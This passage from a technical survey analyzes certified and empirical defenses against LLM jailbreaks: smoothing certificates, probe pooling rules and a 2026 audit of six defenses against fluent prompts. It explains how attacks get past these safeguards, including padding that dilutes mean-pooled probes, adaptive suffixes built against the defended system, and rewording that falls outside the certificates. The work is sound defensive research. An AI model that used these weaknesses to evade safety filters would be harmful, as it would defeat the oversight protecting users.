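In the Llama-2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Swapping 10% of the characters means 16 swaps, about nine of which land in the suffix. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If k is 5, the attack fails on a single copy about 99% of the time, and a vote over ten copies is almost certain to block it. If k is 12, the attack fails on a single copy only about 9% of the time, and the vote blocks it about 0.1% of the time.

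The formula is correct, but nobody can check the assumption for a suffix that an attacker hasn't written yet. Chen and colleagues point out that the assumption is about the task as a whole and gives no certificate for a particular prompt.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests. They found no sharp cutoff. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2, the success rate after i character swaps was roughly

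0.292 × exp(−0.376i) + 0.013

so it declined gradually toward a floor of about 1.3%. Fluent prompts from PAIR generally declined more slowly, to a higher floor.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still produces a jailbreak with a probability of at most ε. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

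α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the altered characters are in the suffix)

and the voting formula stays the same. In their example, an operator accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve falls below that at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with 100 in the suffix, 24 swaps hit at least six suffix characters 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 92.9%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, although by their formula three copies already give 98.6%.

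This figure is too optimistic if some suffixes are more fragile than others. The definition applies to each suffix separately, but the researchers estimate ε from an average over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after any alteration and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is 5%, but no number of copies will stop the suffixes that always work, and an attacker who tests several suffixes can pick one of those. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, so their result predicts how well it will work against familiar attacks but doesn't guarantee protection against every change of a given size.

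### A vote limit for random deletion

A certificate that holds for any attacker has to count the copies that the attacker can't affect. Suppose a defense keeps k randomly chosen tokens out of n in each copy and deletes the rest (k now counts surviving tokens), and a filter votes on each copy. If the attacker can replace r tokens, the share of copies that contain none of them is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

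because there are C(n, k) ways to choose the surviving tokens and C(n − r, k) of them avoid the attacker's positions.

These untouched copies are the same whatever the attacker writes, so their votes can't change. In the worst case, every other vote changes to the wrong answer. The certificate therefore requires

correct share of the vote > 1/2 + touched share

where the touched share is 1 minus the untouched share. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, credit this argument to a 2020 paper on images by Levine and Feizi and adapt it to text.

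If an attacker controls five tokens of a 40-token prompt and each copy keeps four tokens, 52,360 of the 91,390 possible copies (57.3%) contain none of the attacker's tokens. The other 42.7% contain at least one, so the filter has to give the right answer on more than 92.7% of the copies (50% plus 42.7%). If each copy keeps 20 tokens, only 2.4% contain none of the attacker's tokens. The filter would then have to be right on more than 147.6% of the copies, which is impossible, so the method certifies nothing.

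The table gives the largest number of tokens that a copy of this 40-token prompt can keep while a certificate is still possible. If copies keep more, even a unanimous vote can't produce one.

| Tokens the attacker controls | Most tokens a copy can keep | Untouched copies | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 11 | 52.1% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 57.3% | 92.7% |
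| 10 | 2 | 55.8% | 94.2% |
| 19 | 1 | 52.5% | 97.5% |

No setting works with 20 corrupt tokens, which is the same limit of one half found in robust statistics. The method gets close to that limit only by judging one token at a time. Voting over single tokens is like taking the median of their scores, so it misses anything that depends on how words combine.

### What four surviving tokens can say

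A filter is very unlikely to be right on 92.7% of the copies if each copy contains only four random tokens from a 40-token request. Even if the filter flagged every copy with at least one token that reveals the harm on its own, 19 of the 40 tokens would have to be of that kind.

The harmful meaning of a request usually depends on only a few tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on average across 50 AdvBench requests, removing about three tokens would eliminate the harmful meaning. If a 40-token request has three such tokens, only 28% of the copies that keep four tokens contain any of them. A copy with just one, such as the name of a weapon, could equally well come from a history essay, so a filter that flags it will also flag many harmless prompts.

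Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a prompt makes harmful prompts easier to certify. If the filter flags a prompt whenever more than a share τ of its copies look harmful, the certificate requires a vote above τ plus the share of copies the attacker touches. With τ close to zero, the four-token copies need only a 42.7% vote, and 20-token copies can also work if the vote is above 97.6%. However, a low τ also lets an attacker get a harmless prompt flagged by making only a few copies look harmful.

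A low threshold still can't certify a request against an attacker who controls as many tokens as the request has telltale ones. In the generous case above, with five corrupt tokens, the request needs at least six telltale tokens, however many tokens each copy keeps. The proof can't avoid this limit, because an attacker who replaces every telltale token has removed the request. But jailbreaks normally leave the request in place and add to it. A certificate against arbitrary replacements therefore gives up much of its strength to cover changes that would make the prompt harmless.

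### Certified radii from random noise

Chen and colleagues, whose substitution certificates complement erase-and-check, alter each token independently with probability β, either masking it or replacing it with a random one. They also certify a form of SmoothLLM that replaces random characters. A separate language model then tries to restore the damaged text, and a language model prompted as a safety detector classifies the result.

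To find the worst case, they assume nothing about the detector except the share p of altered copies that it flags. They then imagine a detector that flags the same share of the original prompt's copies but concentrates on the copies that the attacked prompt is least likely to produce. Finding this detector is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with the best-value items. If the attacker changes d tokens, masking hides all of them with probability βᵈ, and the flagged share after the attack is at least

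p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.25, masking hides a single changed token in only a quarter of the copies, so an ordinary majority vote can't certify even one change. The flagging threshold therefore has to be as low as one copy in 22,000. It was chosen using harmless prompts from the MTBench benchmark, but false alarms were not measured on separate prompts.

The average certified radius of 6.41 tokens for random replacement comes from a test on 50 AdvBench requests at β = 0.25. The researchers appended padding to each request and applied the noise to everything after its tenth token. In the same test, masking averaged 6.57 tokens and SmoothLLM 5.26 characters. Five characters are about one word, so SmoothLLM's result is much weaker than the other two.

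The radii depend heavily on β. The second column of the table below gives the highest radius that masking could reach if the detector flagged all one million copies used to estimate p.

| β | Ceiling for masking (tokens) | Masking (tokens) | Random replacement (tokens) | SmoothLLM (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 7.13 |
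| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The results for masking are close to the ceiling, so they mostly reflect the choice of β and the threshold. At β = 1, the noise destroys everything after the tenth token, so the detector judges only the first ten. Later changes can't affect its decision, which makes the radius unlimited, but the detector also misses any harmful request that starts after the tenth token.

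Restoring the damaged text before classifying it can help, but the detector then classifies a guess at the original text. When GPT-4o filled in the masked tokens, the average radius for changes anywhere in the prompt was 2.76 tokens. This exceeds the average number of changes the researchers estimate a request can undergo and stay harmful, which is 2.12. They explain that GPT-4o can use context to reconstruct a harmful-looking request even after the telltale words have changed. Restoration can also remove the harmful meaning, as in a published example where a different model changed "hack into" to "log into".

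### Upper bounds from attacks

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that optimizes a 20-token suffix against the whole defended system and tested it on three models. They measured robustness as the share of replies that contain a refusal phrase.

Four defenses that don't use randomness fell to between 0% and 2%. One was a filter that rejects improbable text. On Vicuna, it stopped 98% of the same attack's suffixes when the researchers built them against the undefended model, but none when they built them against the complete system.

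The randomized defenses did much better, with robustness of 80% to 88% for masking, 82% to 86% for random replacement and 62% to 68% for SmoothLLM. The researchers warn that these numbers may overstate robustness, since the noise made the attack's search too erratic to converge. They think masking's lead over SmoothLLM is more plausibly due to its greater randomness, which makes it harder to attack with current methods, than to greater safety.

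They argue that true robustness must be far lower than measured, because adding an instruction not to answer makes their detector label a harmful request as safe. But this doesn't show that an attacker could get a harmful answer, since a model that follows the instruction will refuse. For 20-token suffixes, true robustness could be anywhere below the measured figures. The certificates can't resolve this uncertainty, because they cover only about six or seven changed tokens at β = 0.25 and no insertions.

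### Certificates for insertions and deletions

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, certify text classifiers against inserted and deleted tokens as well as replaced ones. Their method only deletes, but that is enough, because a text and its edited version still share a common subsequence, and random deletion can reduce both to the same fragment. If the method deletes each token with probability ψ and the original text's copies give the right answer with probability μ, then after r insertions they still do so with a probability of at least

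ψʳ × μ

At a deletion rate of 90%, a perfect classifier would keep its majority after six insertions, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not after seven.

A fixed deletion rate removes nearly all of a short message's content, while a long message could tolerate a higher one. AdaptDel therefore raises the rate as texts get longer, so that about the same number of tokens remains on average in any text above a minimum length. An attacker who inserts text also changes the deletion rate, and the proof has to account for that.

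Huang and colleagues tested the method on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with two earlier methods, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, while accuracy without an attack fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by at least 50,000, so this increase corresponds to at most about six more edits.

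Random deletion suits spam and reviews because the evidence is spread throughout the text. A negative film review still sounds negative after losing most of its words. Random deletion suits a long prompt with one harmful sentence much less, because AdaptDel would delete an even larger share of the prompt, and most copies would lose that sentence.

Other smoothing methods disrupt the embeddings instead of the text. Huang and colleagues note that methods which add noise to embeddings and rearrange them give certificates in terms of distance between embeddings. Such a certificate typically doesn't cover even one inserted, deleted or replaced token. Disrupting embeddings may still stop known attacks, but this has to be tested again for each new attack.

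### CluCERT's extra assumptions

CluCERT tries to get larger radii by keeping the altered copies meaningful. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts only the votes of the largest group. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentiment (1.24 with plain masking), 3.51 for news topics (2.78) and 1.16 for math problems (0.80). CluCERT also ran about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method that used a language model to fill in masked words.

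These radii need more assumptions than the deletion certificate. Wang and colleagues multiply the share of touched votes by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the predictions are when words change. At γ = 1 the counting argument holds for any attacker. A smaller γ assumes that the attacker's words change only some of the touched votes, but an attacker will look for words that change as many as possible.

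The synonyms cause another problem, because the proof needs two copies to be identical whenever the attacker's words are among those replaced. Masks meet this requirement because a mask is the same whatever word it covers. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the copies may differ if the attacker changes that word.

Counting only the largest group also affects the proof because it can raise the share of touched copies. If grouping discards half of the copies and all of those are untouched, the touched share among the rest doubles. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the radius if it moves votes toward the correct answer, but an attacker may be able to influence which group is largest. The radius also applies only to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover an attack that changes which words the language model keeps. The reported radii are therefore better treated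 as estimates of robustness to ordinary synonym changes than as limits on what an attacker can do.

Against two existing attacks that alter words or characters, CluCERT did better than the two comparison methods on both news and sentiment tasks. The attacks still succeeded 27% to 41% of the time.

### Noise in a proof and noise in a search

The proof of the deletion certificate is based on counting the identical copies that random deletion produces from the clean and attacked prompts. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, the filter and the noise level, and has unlimited time to search. Its strength depends on how often deletion removes everything the attacker wrote.

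When SmoothLLM alters 10% of the characters, any one character the attacker controls survives in about 90% of the copies. By the counting argument, a majority vote over these copies can't certify the decision against even one changed character. Ten copies are also too few to measure the vote accurately. If all ten agree, the operator can be 99% confident only that the true share of agreeing copies is at least 63%. Establishing the 92.7% needed in the 40-token example would take 61 copies that all agree.

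SmoothLLM's randomness breaks fragile suffixes and makes the attacker's search noisy, as stochastic gradients did for the image defenses. Breaking suffixes helps against attackers who reuse published ones, but the noise only makes new ones harder to design. Evaluators could measure how much of the protection comes from noise by letting the attack average over more random draws at each step and checking whether its success rate keeps rising.

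## Pooling rules in safety probes: mean, maximum and moving windows

A probe needs only one run per prompt, while SmoothLLM and the deletion certificates need many runs of a model or filter. The probe's pooling rule, which combines the token scores, determines how far one part of the prompt can move the final score and whether an attacker can hide a harmful request just by adding harmless text.

### The main rules

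Let s₁ to sₙ be the token scores. Softmax pooling gives token j a weight aⱼ proportional to exp(qⱼ), as attention does. In the simplest version, qⱼ is the score sⱼ, while an attention probe learns a separate vector to compute qⱼ. The last column of the table assumes that all scores lie between −1 and 1 and that the attacker's r neighboring tokens leave the other scores unchanged.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score | What r tokens can do |
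|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Move the score by up to 2r/n |
| Last token | sₙ | Nothing, unless they include the last token |
| Softmax-weighted | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ | Almost anything, if they get most of the weight |
| Maximum | largest sⱼ | Raise it to 1 with a single token, but lower it only by controlling every high-scoring token |
| Maximum of moving averages | largest (sₜ₊₁ + … + sₜ₊ₖ) / k | Raise a window by up to 2r/k, and lower only the r + k − 1 windows they overlap |

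A common variant of the last rule replaces the window with an exponential moving average, eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁, and takes the largest eⱼ. Cunningham and colleagues note that this suits a system that checks text during generation, because the system has to store only one number between tokens.

Some probes pool the activation vectors before computing a score, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). The order makes no difference when a linear probe uses a mean, but it does with a maximum, because the largest values of different coordinates may come from different tokens.

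### Hiding twenty tokens among two hundred

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score +4. An attacker appends harmless text whose tokens each score −1. The table gives the pooled score for different amounts of padding, with softmax weights based on the scores themselves.

| Pooling rule | No padding | 80 tokens | 200 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
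| Mean | 4.00 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −0.99 |
| Last token | 4.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Softmax-weighted | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.68 | −0.01 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Best ten-token window | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With 200 tokens of padding, the mean is (80 − 200)/220 = −0.55, so the prompt passes even though the request is intact. The last-token row understates how well a last-token probe would work on a real model, where attention lets the last token carry information from the request before it.

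Softmax pooling takes much more padding to defeat. Its score is positive exactly when the sum of all the terms sⱼ × exp(sⱼ) is positive. Each request token adds 4 × exp(4), or about 218, while a padding token can subtract at most 0.37, at a score of −1. A token that scores much lower gets almost no weight, so it subtracts less. The attacker therefore needs at least 11,800 padding tokens, whichever tokens they choose.

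An attention probe lacks this protection because it can give a low-scoring token a high weight. A single token that scores −1 can cancel the whole request if its q exceeds that of the request's tokens by 4.4, since its weight is then more than 80 times each of theirs (exp(4.4) ≈ 81).

Kramár and colleagues measured dilution in much longer prompts. They trained probes and chose thresholds on short prompts, then inserted harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of program code. The harmless long prompts in the same test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column of the table covers short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. All figures are percentages.

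| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 | 44.8 |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Maximum of moving averages | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |

Mean pooling missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe did only slightly better. Taking the maximum of ten-token moving averages missed 3% of them and rarely flagged harmless code. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources. An automated search that started from an attention probe and went through about 2,500 designs also arrived at designs based on maxima.

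However, the window-based probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, nearly as many as the probe using the mean. The probe using an exponential moving average missed far fewer, but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

### Why appended text cannot lower the maximum

In a model that generates text, later tokens cannot change the activations of earlier ones. If an attacker appends m tokens to a request of n tokens, the first n scores therefore stay exactly the same, so

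max(s₁, …, sₙ₊ₘ) ≥ max(s₁, …, sₙ)

If the maximum score over the request's own tokens exceeds the threshold, the system flags the request no matter what suffix the attacker adds or how long it is.

Taking the maximum of a probe's token scores is close to what erase-and-check does in suffix mode. The probe's score at token j is the score it would give at the end of a prompt that stopped there, so the maximum covers every version of the prompt cut short from the end. This takes one pass through the model and sets no limit on the number of deleted tokens. Like erase-and-check, it provides no guarantee about false alarms.

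Appending tokens also can't lower the maximum of moving averages or the largest exponential moving average, because every window inside the request keeps its average. The same is true when Kramár and colleagues apply attention weights within each window, because those weights depend only on the tokens in the window. Ordinary softmax pooling lacks this protection because appended tokens reduce the weight on the request's scores, even though the scores themselves don't change.

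Chat software, however, places a marker after the user's message. Any suffix attached to the message comes before this marker and can change its activation, so the guarantee does not cover a request that exceeds the threshold only at the marker. An operator who wants the guarantee has to confirm that harmful requests exceed the threshold at their own tokens.

The guarantee also fails if the attacker puts text before the request, because that text can affect every token of the request and may lower the tokens' scores. Text inserted in the middle can change all the scores after it. The proof therefore does not cover role-play introductions or any rewording of the request.

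Introductions don't always lower the request's scores in practice. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates and tested last-token probes on three models. The probes detected about 95% of the plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the wrapped ones. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the request, despite the low score at the last token. These templates were not designed to fool the probe, though, and an attacker could search for an introduction that lowers the scores of the request itself.

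### A padding test with a different maximum

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested padding on a detector that follows the last token through the model's layers. At each layer, the detector measures how well the token's activation lines up with a learned "harm direction", and a small network classifies the resulting curve. They appended up to 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts and measured F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

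| Version | No padding | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Maximum | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt call the second version max-pooling and recommend it when attackers are likely to add long suffixes. It lost 2.1 points instead of 4.8. But it takes the maximum over the last token's layers, not over the prompt's tokens. Appending text replaces the last token and can change its activation at every layer, so the causal guarantee doesn't apply. A maximum over tokens would still have flagged every prompt whose own tokens had already exceeded the threshold, whatever text was appended.

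The result still shows that last-token detectors lose accuracy gradually, presumably because attention carries information from the request to the end of the prompt. But the test used only ordinary harmless text as padding, not text an attacker had chosen to make the last token look harmless.

### One token can cause a false alarm

Maximum pooling flags a prompt if any token's score exceeds the threshold, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the prompt's length. If each token of a harmless text had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a 10,000-token text would cause a false alarm 63% of the time.

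Doda found that taking the maximum over all positions flagged 100% of the jailbreaks on all three models, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. On the Llama model, the average score for these questions was 0.229 at the last token, but the average maximum was 0.998.

Much of this problem comes from training. Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the same weakness in probes for other concepts. Maximum pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, which the paper attributes to scoring every token with a direction fitted at the last one. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an attention probe that used maxima only after training flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. When the probe also used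 maxima during training, it flagged 7.8%. But a version with 20 maxima instead of ten flagged 82%, so training with maxima does not reliably solve the problem.

Doda also tried a method that uses the order of the scores. It fits one statistical model to the sequences of activations in harmful prompts and another to those in harmless ones, then checks which model fits a new prompt better. It detected 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. But its final score is averaged over the prompt's length, so padding may dilute it. Doda leaves jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

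### Requiring several tokens to agree

A moving average is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Suppose the threshold is 0 and ordinary tokens score −1. A single token scoring +4 triggers maximum pooling, but it takes three such tokens to raise the average of a ten-token window above 0. One token scoring above 9 could still do this alone, so capping token scores would make moving averages less vulnerable to a single token.

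How much an exponential moving average smooths token scores depends on α. If the average starts at −1 and α = 0.1, it takes three tokens in a row scoring +4 to trigger the probe. At α = 0.5, one is enough, because it raises the average to 1.5. Kramár and colleagues used 0.5, which may partly explain why their moving-average probe raised so many false alarms.

Anthropic's probe, described by Cunningham and colleagues, averages scores over 16 tokens during training and uses an exponential moving average in operation. The averaging is meant to keep a single token with a misleadingly high score from flagging an entire conversation. Because the system acts as soon as the average crosses the threshold, the rule amounts to taking the maximum of the moving average over time.

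Training also uses a softmax, but to weight the error at each position rather than to pool the scores. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the shared beginning. The softmax gives the most weight to positions where the probe's score is high, so training hardly penalizes a low score before the harm appears but heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless conversation.

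In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the attack success rate was lowest, about 1.4%, with both the averaging and the weighting, and highest with neither. The threshold allowed 0.1% of ordinary conversations to be refused. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. A first stage can tolerate this many false alarms because they lead to extra computation instead of refusals.

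*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that such probes still rely too much on a few technical terms. Biologists and chemists use many of the same words as people with harmful intentions. During training, the paper's probe averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. For harmless conversations only, training also adds a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary widely. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations made detection worse, since real evidence of harm may be spread over separate places.

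He and colleagues tested the probe on 7,000 harmful exchanges and 11,000 harmless ones, and on a separate set of conversations about biology. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, it improved only slightly on Anthropic's method, and other probes sometimes did better.

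The requirement of eight windows is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap, and each token belongs to up to 16 of them. One token with an extreme score can therefore raise all eight windows, so averaging them protects against it no better than using a single window. Some of the improvement probably comes from the variance penalty or from the new rule's effect on training. Choosing windows that don't overlap would enforce the intended requirement more directly.

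Requiring consecutive high scores also delays detection. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares a detector that acts on the first high score with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which needs two unsafe tokens in a row. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the first detector caught 83.6% of 813 unsafe responses with a median delay of 5 tokens, and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% with a median delay of 7. With a 1% limit, the delays were 8.3 and 17 tokens, respectively. The detectors differ in other ways, so the decision rule may account for only part of the difference in delay.

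### Mixed results for last-token probes

Studies without deliberate padding have mixed results on whether to pool at all. Most of them report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used activations from the prompt and the written reasoning to predict whether reasoning models would give a harmful answer. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, AUROC averaged 92.5% with maximum pooling, 91.3% with the mean and 72.0% with the last token. The last-token score depended heavily on which token was read, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. They took the maximum of each internal feature before applying a learned readout, so added text can still lower the final score by raising a feature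 that counts against harm.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Using only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952 across 20 domains, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. No text was longer than 512 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long prompts. The paper also tried robust statistics outside the pooling step, using medians or trimmed means to find the centers of the harmful and harmless training examples, but this changed the AUROC by less than 0.001.

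Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes on complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B and on the same responses during generation. On complete responses the mean did best, with an AUROC of 0.982, and the other three were between 0.965 and 0.972. During generation the differences were much larger:

| Probe | Harmful responses detected | Safe responses flagged |
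|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Maximum of moving averages | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% |

These results are fairly consistent if probing the last token works well only when the model has gathered the relevant information there. That may be true at the end of a finished exchange but not in the middle of a chain of reasoning. AUROC on complete texts also doesn't measure how well a probe works when a system checks its score hundreds of times and acts on the first alarm.

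### A bound from contraction

The causal guarantee covers only text after the request. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tries to limit the effect of small changes anywhere in a prompt. A state space model processes text by updating a state vector h at each token. In the linear version,

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

where uₜ is the token's embedding and A and B are learned matrices. A classifier then computes a score from the final state.

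Suppose an attacker can shift every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ the same for B. If rₜ is the most that any coordinate of the state can move, then

rₜ ≤ ‖A‖ rₜ₋₁ + δ‖B‖

If ‖A‖ is below 1 (the contraction condition), each step shrinks the earlier error before adding a new one, so the total never exceeds δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖), however long the text is. An exponential moving average is a simple example, with A = 1 − α and B = α. The bound is then δ, so if no token's score moves by more than δ, neither does the average.

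The condition isn't necessary in general, though Thapliyal states that it is both necessary and sufficient. If A is a two-by-two matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the upper right corner, ‖A‖ is 2, but A² is zero, so every error disappears after two steps.

Thapliyal trained a small classifier on 10,000 online comments, with a penalty whenever ‖A‖ exceeded 1, and tested it on 600 others. The penalty reduced ‖A‖ from 1.091 to 0.999. The share of correctly classified comments with a certificate rose from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 25.7% at δ = 0.001. Both values of δ are tiny shifts in an embedding, though. At δ = 0.0001, the certificate doesn't cover the change caused by a typical typing error, let alone by replacing a word.

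Contraction can also make harmful requests harder to detect, because a token's effect on the state fades faster when ‖A‖ is smaller. At ‖A‖ = 0.9, at most 12% of that effect remains after 20 more tokens, so a classifier that uses only the final state could miss a harmful request followed by a short suffix. Taking the maximum score over all positions would avoid this.

The paper's formal results "apply only to the toy LTI setting", meaning the small linear classifier. They don't cover Thapliyal's larger jailbreak detector, which has nonlinear parts and uses token embeddings from the language model Mamba-130M. That detector caught every attack in a fixed test on JailbreakBench. At its default threshold, it also flagged 55.7% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, but a higher threshold reduced this to 1.0% and still caught 99.0% of the attacks.

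A plain logistic regression on the mean of the same embeddings separated harmful and harmless prompts at least as well. The mean gave an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.718 for the last token. This gap is expected because the embeddings come straight from the model's vocabulary table, before attention or any other processing has passed information from earlier tokens to the last one.

Adaptive attacks defeated the larger detector on plainly worded requests. An attacker who could see only the score and replaced one token at a time got 28 of 30 requests below the threshold within ten steps. An attacker with access to the gradients succeeded with all 30. Success means that the detector missed the altered text, not that a model gave a harmful answer. Neither attack worked on requests inside role-play templates. Thapliyal suggests that templates spread the harmful signal over many tokens, but in the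 paper's own token-by-token analysis, the template's words add little to the score and sometimes lower it.

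## An August 2026 audit with fluent jailbreak prompts

Researchers designed most of the prompt defenses described so far to counter optimized suffixes. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit that tested six defenses on fluent jailbreaks instead. They identified the assumption behind each defense, predicted the results they would see if fluent prompts violated it, and fixed those predictions before inspecting the data.

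Two of the six defenses are SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. Of the other four, one fills in masked words, one rewrites the prompt, one measures how improbable the prompt is, and one monitors whole conversations.

### Masking, rewriting and perplexity

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that masks random words in several copies of a prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over its answers to the restored copies. If more than 60% of the words are masked, the defense deletes the masks instead, because guessing that much text could change its meaning. The method has certificates for text classification but not for jailbreaks. With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna-13B recognized and refused 68% of PAIR prompts written against the defended system. It refused 28% without a defense and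 at most 56% with SmoothLLM.

Semantic smoothing also votes over altered copies, but the model itself rewrites each copy, for example by correcting spelling, paraphrasing or summarizing. A small trained network chooses among seven kinds of rewriting for each prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* reports that in adaptive tests on Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. With randomly chosen rewrites, the rates were 58% and 68%, so much of the protection came from the network's choices.

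A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. If pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts, many of them very short, scored even higher, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 prompts with optimized suffixes but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

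### Results for single prompts

Pratap and colleagues assembled 100 jailbreak prompts, taking some from more than 40 public sources and writing others themselves. They ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local machine. The runs produced 13,800 records, many of them for the same prompts at different settings of a defense. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each answer by whether it complied with the harmful intent. Three people checked a subset of the labels, but the paper gives no agreement rate.

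The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
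| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defense lowered the mean success rate by more than 2.67 points, and two raised it. The rate went up in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense, with the largest increase, from 24% to 38%, for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defense. On these prompts, replacing Granite with OLMo would have lowered the success rate more than adding any of the five defenses.

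### Theorems that do not apply

The guarantees of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check cover a harmful request with a limited amount of attack text added to it. The audit's fluent prompts have no separate attack text to remove, and Pratap and colleagues attribute both defenses' failures to this.

The erase-and-check theorem covers only prompts that contain the original request intact, so a fluent jailbreak that rewords the request can get through without violating the theorem's bound.

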